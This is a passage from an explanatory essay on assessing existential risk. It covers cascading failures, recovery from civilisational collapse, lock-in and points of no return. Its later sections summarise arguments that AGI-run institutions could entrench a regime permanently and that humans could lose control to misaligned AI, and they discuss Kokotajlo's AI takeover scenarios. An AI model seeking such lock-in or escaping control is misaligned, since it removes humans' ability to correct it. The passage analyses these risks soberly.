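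The Cambridge centre defines a critical system as one that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". It sorts these systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Higher-level systems depend on lower-level ones. People die directly when their cells or organs fail, whereas food supply, health care and other high-level systems keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. The words "in its current form" matter because losing a high-level system could kill a large part of the population and bring down organised society without making human life impossible.

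Failures spread through natural processes, human networks and replicators. Wind can carry dust around the planet, and ocean currents can carry toxins. Human networks include air travel, trade and the internet. Replicators are things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, and Avin and colleagues also include ideas that encourage people to pass them on. Failures spread fastest when these mechanisms combine. For example, a worm on the internet could shut down health and security systems and then disrupt mines and power plants, reducing the supply of materials and electricity to everything else.

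The third part covers how people fail to prevent a catastrophe. They may fail as individuals, in their dealings with one another, through their institutions, or at a level beyond any single institution. The paper's real-world example is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Staff moved between the industry and its regulator, and groupthink made the problem worse. The disaster was local, but the same conflict of interest could weaken oversight of a technology with worldwide effects.

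The accidental release of a deadly virus from a laboratory shows how the three parts fit together. Avin and colleagues use this example, although they don't follow it as far as collapse.

1. **The system that fails.** The virus first attacks the human body. For civilisation to collapse, higher-level systems would have to fail too, for instance because so many workers were ill or afraid to leave home that power stations, ports and food distribution stopped.
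2. **The spread.** The virus copies itself, passes through air and water, and crosses oceans in airline passengers.
3. **The failure of prevention and response.** A technician lacks skill or misjudges the danger, the laboratory has too few staff or rewards the wrong behaviour, and no international body monitors laboratories and enforces the rules.

The weakest step in the argument is the first, from mass illness to the failure of food and power supplies. COVID-19 reached almost every country and killed millions of people, but most food and electricity supplies kept running. Anyone who claims that a pandemic could cause civilisation to collapse has to explain why the next one would be different. It might kill far more of the workers who run essential services, for example, or begin when those services were already failing.

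The third step matters most for policy. A natural pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases might damage the same systems and spread in the same way as the laboratory virus, but preventing it would require vets instead of laboratory inspectors.

The classification also highlights remedies that work against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Methods of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them, whereas deflecting asteroids would help only against the first. Avin and colleagues add that a measure's priority also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard, though their tables contain no probabilities. The eight scenarios they classify include weaponised AI, but this shows only that they considered it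 plausible enough to classify.

### Collapse without an extraordinary hazard

Most of those eight scenarios begin with something spectacular. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that a catastrophe could begin with something small. They presented the argument at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk in 2016, and the centre has since reprinted it in an anthology. They use the same terms as the icy step and combine them in a formula:

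$$\text{existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and exposure is where the two meet.

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can guide thinking but can't produce a real estimate. It shows how a modest hazard could be as dangerous as a huge one. Suppose an assessor scores each factor from 0 to 10. A hazard of 9 that strikes a robust society, with vulnerability and exposure both at 2, gives $9 \times 2 \times 2 = 36$. A hazard of 2 gives the same result if vulnerability is 6 and exposure is 3.

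Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. If a physics experiment went wrong and made this region of space uninhabitable, better institutions would not help. They call such a threat an existential hazard and argue that it would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but that a catastrophe can also happen without one. Something still has to trigger it, but that could be a minor event or a series of them that nobody notices.

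They support this with studies of past civilisations. They take from Diamond the idea that collapse can be a long process with many interacting causes, and from the historian Niall Ferguson the idea that a complex society can seem stable for years until a slight disturbance tips it into crisis, as one more grain of sand can bring down a sandcastle. Neither kind of collapse requires an extraordinary hazard.

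Those civilisations were all regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of weakness could now bring down civilisation everywhere, because once-separate civilisations have merged into one. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen. A connected world can also send help to a failing region, which many earlier societies could not expect.

Their main practical contribution is to sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, using categories that lawyers already know.

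- *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air. Legislation can do little about them.
- *Passive* vulnerabilities result from omission. Nobody has built a system to warn of super-eruptions, and governments have invested too little in alternative foods.
- *Active* vulnerabilities result from negligence. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, so one disease could ruin a large share of the harvest, and many countries have centralised power grids that a solar storm could disable.
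- *Intentional* vulnerabilities exist because someone wants them. Intelligence services keep quiet about flaws in widely used software so that they can exploit them later, and nuclear states keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false.

Exposure has parallel categories. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent billions rebuilding the city, knowing that the site would remain unsafe. People had good reasons to return to their homes, but by returning they chose to be exposed.

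Sorting weaknesses in this way gives a government something to act on. It can't prevent a solar storm, but it can require grid operators to keep spare transformers and hold them responsible if they don't. It can also start to adapt before a disaster, regardless of others' progress in removing the hazard. Liu and colleagues warn that a simple technical fix can create a false sense of security if the underlying weakness remains. They also admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new dangers, as medical treatment sometimes does.

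One of their examples, AI surveillance combined with autonomous drones, shows how reducing one risk could increase two others. Such a system might help governments stop a rogue group from engineering a pandemic. But a totalitarian regime could use it to find and repress opponents, and it could also make nuclear deterrence less stable by revealing where a rival hides its nuclear forces.

### How failures cascade

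A modest shock can bring down civilisation only if the damage grows. Kemp and colleagues use the term *risk cascade* for a chain in which one harm sets off further linked risks. *Systemic risk* is the potential for individual failures to spread until the whole system fails. Alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure, they include people's responses as a fourth determinant of risk, because reactions to a shock can make it worse. When food becomes scarce, for example, governments may ban exports to protect their own citizens, which raises prices for everyone else.

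The centre's associates have studied food more closely than any other case. In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood collected evidence on how climate change could cause societies to collapse through food insecurity. Since nobody has observed a global collapse, they looked for evidence on what contributes to one. According to Kemp and colleagues, this evidence came from 41 studies and covered mortality, conflict and emigration.

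Richards and her co-authors arranged the evidence in a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the cause and effect change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies a disturbance, and a loop with an odd number dampens it.

In a simple loop of three arrows, a smaller harvest increases hunger (minus), hunger increases conflict (plus), and conflict reduces the next harvest by driving farmers off their land (minus). Because the loop has two minus signs, it amplifies the shock, and each bad harvest makes the next one worse. In a different loop, a smaller harvest raises prices (minus), higher prices encourage farmers to plant more (plus), and more planting increases the next harvest (plus). Because this loop has only one minus sign, it dampens the shock.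 Both loops could operate in the same country at once, and the outcome would depend on which was stronger.

Richards's Cambridge thesis, *Reframing global warming for better risk management*, reports thousands of feedback loops. Just eight quantities would form 16,064 separate loops if they all affected one another. A large count shows that the quantities are closely connected, but not that the loops which amplify a shock are stronger than those which dampen it. A causal loop diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size. Evidence about hunger and conflict in particular countries is also very different from evidence about the fall of civilisation everywhere.

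Researchers have quantified some links in the chain. Kemp and colleagues report that, in the four largest maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in any year rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C. These figures support the first link, from climate to harvests, much better than they support the later ones.

Asaf Tzachor of CSER has proposed four ways the global food system could collapse, summarised by TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems. In one, demand for meat and dairy leads farmers to clear more land and use it more intensively. This adds to warming, which melts permafrost and causes forest fires, both of which release more greenhouse gases. Tzachor offers these hypotheses partly to help policymakers find where intervention would do the most good.

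By 2025 researchers at the centre had extended the idea of cascades from food to global catastrophic risk in general. They compare the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back down, but a hard enough push sends it over the ridge, and it keeps rolling into another valley, where conditions may be far worse. The push is the hazard. The height of the ridge depends on how vulnerable society is, and a gentle push is enough if the ridge is low. They call the roll down the other side *amplification*.

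The Cambridge centre's researchers think that three long-term trends have made the world more vulnerable. Countries have become more interconnected and more alike in what they grow and how they organise themselves, and they depend more heavily on technology that no single person understands. Each trend also brings benefits. Trade feeds a country after a bad harvest, and high-yield crops have fed billions. But the researchers worry that the same changes which protect people from small shocks leave them more exposed to very large ones.

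A thought experiment with ladders shows how linking things together can reduce the average number of failures while raising the chance that everything fails at once. A hundred ladders lean against a wall, and each has a 1% chance of falling this year, independently of the others. On average one ladder falls, and the chance that all of them fall is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$, which is effectively zero. Suppose that tying them together cuts each ladder's chance of falling to 0.1%, but means that if one falls they all do. The average number of falls drops to 0.1 a year, so the ladders seem ten times safer, but the chance of losing all of them has risen to 1 in 1,000.

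The ladders are an extreme case, because real networks are less tightly tied together. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The blockage caused trouble on several continents, as a systemic account would predict, and is good evidence that shocks can spread a long way. But shipping companies rerouted some vessels, others waited, and world trade recovered, so the episode is weak evidence that such shocks end in collapse.

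Some vulnerabilities stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Kemp and colleagues call this *latent risk*. One example is stratospheric aerosol injection, which governments might one day use to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic crisis then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly when people were least able to cope.

### Hazards one by one, or the system as a whole

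Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare the older way of thinking about catastrophe with the story of Noah, in which a single disaster comes from outside and one man survives because he knew it was coming and built a boat. Researchers who list threats and study them separately work in a similar way. The advantage is that each hazard has specialists who can often say how likely it is and whether a particular measure would stop it. Astronomers, for example, know how to look for asteroids, and virologists know how to test vaccines.

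A list of hazards can miss how much the harm depends on where they occur. In a study included in Beard and Hobson's anthology, Mani, Tzachor and Cole plotted active volcanoes alongside the places where global trade and manufacturing depend on a few pieces of infrastructure. They concluded that an eruption near one of these places could do worldwide harm even if it were much smaller than the very large eruptions that are usually feared. Although eruptions cannot be prevented, governments and companies can build alternative routes and factories elsewhere.

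The same shift in attention, from the hazard alone to the systems it could disrupt, changes how one would judge a weapon. Besides estimating how many people an attack would kill, one would ask whether it could close ports, cut off electricity or leave the police unable to keep order, and how governments would react. An attack that killed few people might matter more than a massacre if it disabled something that millions of people depend on.

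Critics object that this account is too broad to show which weaknesses matter most. Almost any feature of society can count as a weakness, and Liu and colleagues even include greeting customs that help diseases spread. A government with a limited budget needs to know what to fix first. One critic of the centre's work on climate and food argued that even if several trends weaken the food supply, a global catastrophe would have to be caused almost entirely by some other event, and that the food system is likely to become more robust in other ways.

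The objection is even stronger for extinction. A disaster that kills everyone has to begin, grow to a global scale and then reach the most isolated survivors. Cascades travel through networks, so they do the least harm to people who depend least on those networks, such as subsistence farmers and remote islanders. Losing electricity and trade might kill billions and still leave many millions alive. Few of the routes the centre's researchers describe lead to extinction without a further hazard.

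The Cambridge centre concedes that a catastrophe would have to be extreme to cause human extinction. But it argues that a collapse of civilisation could leave small, scattered groups of survivors whom a later shock might kill, and that a collapse is worth preventing even if it doesn't lead to extinction.

The systemic view can help a government compare remedies. As an invented example, suppose that an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war each have a 1% chance of happening this century, and that each would have a 50% chance of causing a global famine. Ignoring the small chance that more than one happens, the total risk of famine is $3 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1.5\%$. A food programme that halves the chance of famine after any of them cuts the total to 0.75%. Eliminating one hazard cuts it only to 1%, so the food programme is better.

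But suppose that nuclear war has a 10% chance and the others stay at 1%. The total is now 6%. The food programme reduces it to 3%, whereas preventing nuclear war reduces it to 1%. This reverses the ranking, which nobody could have known without estimating the hazards separately. The critics are therefore right that a map of connections can't set priorities by itself. However, a list of hazards would not have included the food programme, and Liu and colleagues say they want to add to the study of hazards, not replace it.

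### Where the centre's researchers differ

The threshold for a global catastrophe is unsettled. In 2022, Kemp and his co-authors set it at a loss of 25% of the world's population. Three years later, Kemp and other CSER researchers used 10% as a rough guide when writing about systemic risk. A disaster that killed a billion people, about 12% of the population, would meet only the lower threshold.

Views also differ on which dangers deserve most attention. Rees's best-known warnings concern new technologies. In *The Era of Global Risk*, which Beard and colleagues edited and which presents its contributors' personal views, Kemp argues that people who consider climate change less serious than technological risks often misunderstand what a climate catastrophe would involve. He expects much of the danger to come from indirect effects such as conflict and famine, which estimates of heat deaths would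 omit.

The contributors also differ in how far they blame particular people. Natalie Jones argues that researchers focus too much on dangerous individuals and institutions and neglect the systems of extraction and oppression in which they operate. Kemp agrees that unjust systems matter, but he calls climate change a "tragedy of the elite", in which those systems give a small number of actors the power to do great harm and a reason to do it. The difference is mainly one of emphasis, but it affects where a government would start. A government can regulate or negotiate directly with the few companies or states that create most of a hazard, but if the incentives are at fault, others will take their place until those incentives change.

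## Testing whether an outcome can be reversed

A collapse or a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition only if the loss is permanent, so an assessor needs a way to tell whether people could recover from it.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

An outcome can be irreversible because nobody survives, because the survivors can't rebuild, because a regime keeps itself in power, or because knowledge or devices have spread and nobody can recall them.

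The test for extinction is whether any surviving group is large enough to keep reproducing. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex. A smaller group might survive, but inbreeding would make it more likely to die out.

If people survive, the assessor looks for an obstacle that would stop every surviving group from rebuilding before something else killed them all. A climate in which crops failed everywhere for hundreds of thousands of years might be such an obstacle, but a shortage of coal in one region would not.

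We can test whether a regime is reversible by listing the ways regimes have ended and checking whether any is still possible. One remaining way can make the outcome reversible, provided its odds are not negligible.

The spread of knowledge or devices can be reversed if someone could find every copy and stop people making more. Devices are easier to eliminate than knowledge. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them. Bans have a mixed record. In a companion draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez could think of hardly any technology that every country had banned, and all of those had a working substitute. For example, states banned blinding lasers under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and developers instead produced lasers that blind people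 temporarily.

The spread of a weapon can make a hazard permanent, even if the spread is not itself a catastrophe. If a weapon's existence creates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over 1,000 years is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Better defences could reduce the annual risk even if nobody could recall the weapon, so an assessor should also ask whether the remaining copies could be made harmless.

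### The record of fallen states

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists the start and end dates of more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties in 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp chose states because "civilisations" and "societies" are much harder to date.

An earlier, much smaller study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) reached a different result with a version of Kemp's data that, according to the website Resilience, covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) calls this the first quantitative support for the theory that states become less resilient over time. Conquests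 and droughts may bring states down, but older states seem more vulnerable to them.

These figures describe how states end and provide little evidence about recovery. Kemp warns that an entry in the dataset may mark the collapse of a whole society, a change in the form of government such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a new dynasty. The dataset does not yet record what happened to people afterwards. He also left out 30 cases because their dates or statehood were too uncertain, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which are some of the best-known examples in debates about collapse.

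Populations have recovered from large losses at very different speeds. After the Black Death, Europe's population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed around 140,000 people, but the city regained its former population within a decade. Rome's population did not return to its ancient peak until the 1930s, more than 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

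All of these places recovered while other parts of the world were still functioning. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and much of what Rome's scholars and engineers knew survived in Constantinople and the Islamic world. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no outside source of food, tools or teachers. No known collapse has killed more than about 20% of the world's population, so there is no example of recovery from a larger loss. The historical record also couldn't include a case of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

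### Kemp's argument in *Goliath's Curse*

Kemp developed a theory of why states fall in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. According to CSER, the book draws on the dataset and the study of ageing states. A "Goliath" is a society built on hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. Kemp argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could seize stored grain, where a few people could monopolise the best weapons, and where geography made it hard to leave.

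The curse is that such societies weaken themselves. Rulers take a growing share of the wealth, members of the elite fight over it, corruption spreads and ordinary people become poorer. Eventually a drought or an invasion that the state could once have survived destroys it. As the Hindustan Times notes in its account of Kemp's research, the fall of the Western Roman Empire in 476 followed centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeat.

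Kemp also argues that many people were better off after their rulers fell. They escaped taxes and forced labour, and some populations seem to have become taller and healthier, judging by their skeletons. The skeletal evidence is ambiguous, though, because survivors may have eaten better only because fewer people shared the land. If Kemp is right, a state's failure to recover was not always a loss for its subjects, and the return of large states is the wrong measure of recovery.

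He expects the next collapse to do more harm than past ones. Today's states form a single global Goliath, some of its rulers have nuclear weapons, and most people no longer know how to feed themselves. Past climate shifts were also mostly regional and smaller than the warming expected this century. He still thinks people can avoid a collapse by cutting nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions and making societies more democratic.

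### The case for recovery

Rodriguez first asked whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction. She considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thought extinction within a generation was unlikely in every case. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could live on stored food while they learned to farm and fish. She thought extinction would become more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

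Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is $0.99^{800}$, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%.

The assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others' is the weak point, as she acknowledges. If there is also a 2% chance that cold or disease reaches and kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are.

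Rodriguez also asked whether the survivors' descendants would industrialise again. Farming began separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects it would return quickly in a stable climate. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez guessed that the step from farming to industry takes about 10,000 years on average, and that survivors could do it 3 to 90 times faster because they would inherit tools, books and institutions. Her best guess was therefore 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain had been very lucky.

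The estimated speed-up comes from multiplying several guesses. The largest is that surviving institutions and values would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster, which she calls very speculative. Without that guess, recovery would be roughly 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first industrialisation, so at the low end it would be slower.

The philosopher William MacAskill also argues that recovery is likely in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, as many as were alive around 2500 BC, and they would have machines to copy and libraries to consult. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a forum discussion, mentions that some of Rodriguez's research went into the book. The book and that research should therefore not count as independent support.

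### The case for doubt

When Rodriguez published the draft on stagnation, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was climate change, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and keep it that way for hundreds of thousands of years.

A shortage of accessible coal could also hinder recovery. The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since used much of it. Rodriguez replies that large open mines remain and that charcoal can replace coal for many purposes, though not everywhere. She thinks there is enough for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many. MacAskill worries that burning the remaining accessible coal would make recovery harder, which gives governments a reason besides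 climate change to leave it in the ground.

People can also forget how to do things even with examples in front of them. Islanders in the Torres group, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans largely stopped building in concrete until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills because they have few teachers, and most pupils learn a skill slightly less well than the person who taught them.

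Books are the best answer to this worry. The world has 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors could learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry from library books. But surgeons and toolmakers also depend on practical knowledge that few people have written down, and after two generations perhaps nobody would remember it.

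Further disasters could interrupt a recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a civilisation recovering from one catastrophe may be less able to withstand the next. Rodriguez's work on extinction explicitly leaves out second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation, so its optimistic conclusion applies only to the first generation or so.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. In his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, he is more concerned with which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. A society with factories and power stations but universal slavery would have recovered its industry but would still be much worse than today's.

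### Where recovery might begin

Recovery would be much easier if some countries never collapsed. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, including Kemp, (2026) reviewed 152 documents to find which places were best prepared for three kinds of disaster: a sudden loss of sunlight, a widespread loss of infrastructure, and a pandemic. Australia did best and was the only country directly named in the documents as resilient to all three. It is far from the most likely nuclear targets and produces a lot of food in several climate zones.

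No country was a complete refuge. Australia, for example, depends on trade, and a feature that helps in one disaster can hurt in another. During COVID-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, partly because they could close their borders. If the power grid collapsed, the same isolation would leave them far from help.

Jehn and colleagues say their results are not a definitive ranking. They counted how often a country appeared in the literature or seemed to have the features the literature lists as helpful, so heavily studied countries appeared more often. David Denkenberger, an outside researcher who has worked with Jehn before, told Live Science that a useful next step would be to estimate how likely and how severe the different disasters are. The review is weaker evidence for the exact order of countries than for the broader claim that some regions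 would suffer much less than others.

It also found that democratic institutions, low inequality and low corruption helped in every kind of disaster. A government can change these before a disaster, unlike its country's location. The finding fits the argument of *Goliath's Curse*, but Kemp worked on both, so the agreement is not fully independent.

### A small model of recovery

A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of recovery. Suppose that civilisation has collapsed and that in each century the survivors recover with probability $r$ or go extinct with probability $e$. Otherwise they enter the next century in the same position. The chance that they never recover is the chance of extinction in the first century, plus the chance of it in the second, and so on:

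$$e + (1-r-e)\,e + (1-r-e)^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{r+e}$$

With $r = 20\%$ and $e = 1\%$, this is $1/21$, or about 5%. If $r$ is 2%, it is $1/3$, or about 33%. The existential risk from a technology by way of collapse is this value multiplied by the probability that the technology causes a collapse. If that probability is 5% in both cases, the existential risk is about 0.24% in the first and 1.7% in the second, which is seven times higher because recovery is slower.

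Rodriguez's estimates fit the same formula. If recovery takes 10,000 years on average, its annual rate is 1 in 10,000. She combined this with two rates of natural extinction. One is 1 in 870,000 a year, derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*, and the other is 1 in 14,000 a year, for our own species. The formula gives recovery a 99% chance with the first rate and a 58% chance with the second, matching her table. Her headline range of 97% to 99.99% is less robust than it looks because it uses the lower extinction rate and the faster recovery times.

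$r$ and $e$ are constant in the model, but $r$ might rise as the population grew or fall as books rotted and machines rusted. Suppose that it is 20% for three centuries and then drops to 1%, while $e$ stays at 1%. About half of the possible histories would still be in collapse after 300 years, and half of those would end in extinction. The total chance of never recovering would be 27%, more than five times the original figure.

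An assessor who does not know $r$ can also underestimate the risk by averaging the possible values of $r$ before applying the formula. If 20% and 2% seem equally likely, the chance of never recovering is 19%, the average of the formula's results for the two values (5% and 33%). Applying the formula to the average $r$ of 11% gives only 8%. Most of the risk comes from the pessimistic case, so leaving it out as unlikely can be a serious mistake.

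The model also treats every recovery as complete and final, which leaves out Belfield's worry. If one recovery in ten led to a lasting tyranny, the chance of a permanent loss with $r = 20\%$ would rise from 5% to about 14%. A recovered civilisation might also collapse again, with fewer resources for the next attempt. And because $e$ is above zero, the model's survivors must eventually recover or die out, which rules out a society that stagnates for as long as the Earth is habitable.

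### Lock-in, when nothing collapses

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a regime, that has become able to keep itself in place indefinitely. None of the measures of collapse would detect it, because a society can lose its long-term prospects while its harvests are good and its population is growing.

Lasting indefinitely is a demanding standard. A dictatorship with a 20% chance of falling each century has about an 11% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of falling each century would have to be no more than about 0.007%. Its rulers would have to prevent nearly everything that can end a regime.

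Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They describe how an institution run by such systems might deal with each threat to its survival.

| How a regime can end | What an institution run by AGI might do |
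|---|---|
| Its founders die and their successors want something else | Store the founders' values in AI systems and keep many exact copies |
| Officials or soldiers disobey | Replace them with AI systems designed and tested for loyalty |
| Its values change gradually | Reset systems to their original state and compare the judgements of many copies |
| Rivals overthrow it | Use economic and military dominance to watch rivals and stop them arming |
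| A natural disaster destroys it | Spread copies widely and use energy sources that don't need sunlight |

They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible and leave open how likely it is. They also note that lock-in could protect something good, such as liberal democracy.

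In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes ways an outcome could become permanent without a single ruler. People who lived for ever might never change their political views, whereas now each generation partly replaces the views of the last. People might also alter their own minds, or design their descendants, so that they could not abandon a belief. If defence became much easier than attack, whoever first settled a region of space could hold it permanently. MacAskill is arguing against the view that the effects of almost everything people do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually fade.

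One objection is that the argument rests on technology nobody has built. Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century relied on lock-in, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest points of his case. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue its designers' goals. They answer that if people keep building more capable systems without solving this problem, humans could permanently lose control to the AI itself, which would defeat the rulers' plan but still be a lock-in.

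Another objection is that few rulers would want to bind themselves for ever, because an institution that kept to their first instructions would eventually refuse their later ones. This makes a deliberate and complete lock-in less likely. The objection applies less to a regime that removes one threat after another, because its rulers need only want to stay in power for the next year.

The fall of past regimes isn't enough to rule out lock-in. All of those regimes depended on people who aged, disagreed and sometimes refused orders, and the argument for lock-in is that future rulers might not need such people. The finding that a state's risk of ending levels off after about 200 years also means that the historical record shows no maximum age for a state. But anyone who predicts lock-in should explain how the regime would survive each of the threats in the table.

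## Finding the point of no return

The fourth step of the assessment is to find the point of no return, the last moment at which available action could still prevent the irreversible outcome. A permanent dictatorship, for example, may be impossible to undo but easy to prevent if people act early enough.

### Three dates that people confuse

A canoeist drifting towards a waterfall at 3 metres a second needs 30 seconds to paddle to the bank, so she has to start at least 90 metres from the edge. If the wind carries the sound away from her and she doesn't hear the falls until she is 60 metres from the edge, she still has 20 seconds before she goes over, but her last chance to reach the bank passed 10 seconds earlier.

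The outcome became unavoidable 90 metres from the edge, she could tell at 60 metres, and it happened at the edge. With an outboard motor, she could have reached the bank in 10 seconds. Her point of no return would then have been 30 metres from the edge, and she would have heard the noise in time to act. Nobody can date a point of no return without specifying who could act and what means they have.

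In a large catastrophe the three dates may be centuries apart. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story, the regime takes over thousands of years before the eruption that ends humanity. The point of no return could be earlier than the takeover, for instance when the future rulers gained so much control over surveillance that nobody could stop them. People might find out long afterwards, or never, as could happen in Greaves's secret lock-in.

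Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, applied the idea to his own subject. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined an AI-induced point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He gave three examples:

- A developer has built a superhuman system and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon release their own.
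- Weaker systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down.
- AI-written persuasion has divided people so deeply that governments no longer take warnings seriously.

In each example, AI systems might not take control until years after the point of no return. Someone who spends a decade training to work on the problem may therefore qualify too late to help. In a later review, Kokotajlo stood by a related argument that the point will probably come before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth. If he is right, people who wait for an economic boom before acting will act too late. His examples show that the point of no return could come years before AI takes control, but they are weak evidence that it will, because each assumes that persuasion or regulation has become hopeless, which is hard to establish while people are still trying.

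### Why the point is usually a slope

Unlike the canoeist, who has one option and loses it all at once, a society has many options and usually loses them one by one. Suppose a movement takes permanent control of the world in four steps, by taking over the courts, the press, the police and finally the armies. Each step adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. In the invented units used earlier, the future is worth 100 without the dictatorship and 5 under it, so its expected value falls from 100 to about 76, then 53, 29 and 5.

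The last move destroys 83% of the value that was left, the largest proportion of the four. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy 90%, none of the four moves qualifies, although together they destroy 95%. An assessor who compares each year only with the year before could therefore miss the catastrophe. Comparing each year with a fixed starting date avoids this.

People can sometimes reopen an option, but doing so tends to get harder. A court ruling might stop the movement before the first move, but by the time the third has been made, stopping it might take a general strike or a mutiny.

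The Greenland ice sheet is a physical example of a system that could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing at the time. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air, which melts it faster. Studies put the threshold at roughly 1 to 3 °C of warming, beyond which the melting would continue until most of the ice had gone. That would take a thousand years or more and raise the sea by about 7 metres.

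Some models suggest that the ice sheet could survive crossing this temperature threshold if temperatures fell again within a few centuries. The point of no return therefore depends on people's ability to cool the planet as well as on the physics of ice. For a new technology, it depends almost entirely on laws, budgets and alliances, which makes it harder to locate than a temperature threshold but easier to change.

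### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people so often act too late: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

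His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but they could not have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see the harm, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing one of them meant changing many others too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and are inexpensive to fix. Licensing delivery drones on one route for one year meets this standard, but closing a city's loading bays to make room for them does not.

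Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, pointed out a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and people who can't foresee any harm can't tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Every choice also opens some options and closes others, so simply counting them is no use. But Croy argues that people are rarely so ignorant. In 1990 they could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He recommends that developers include some easily corrected designs among those they pursue, but doesn't demand that every design be easy to correct.

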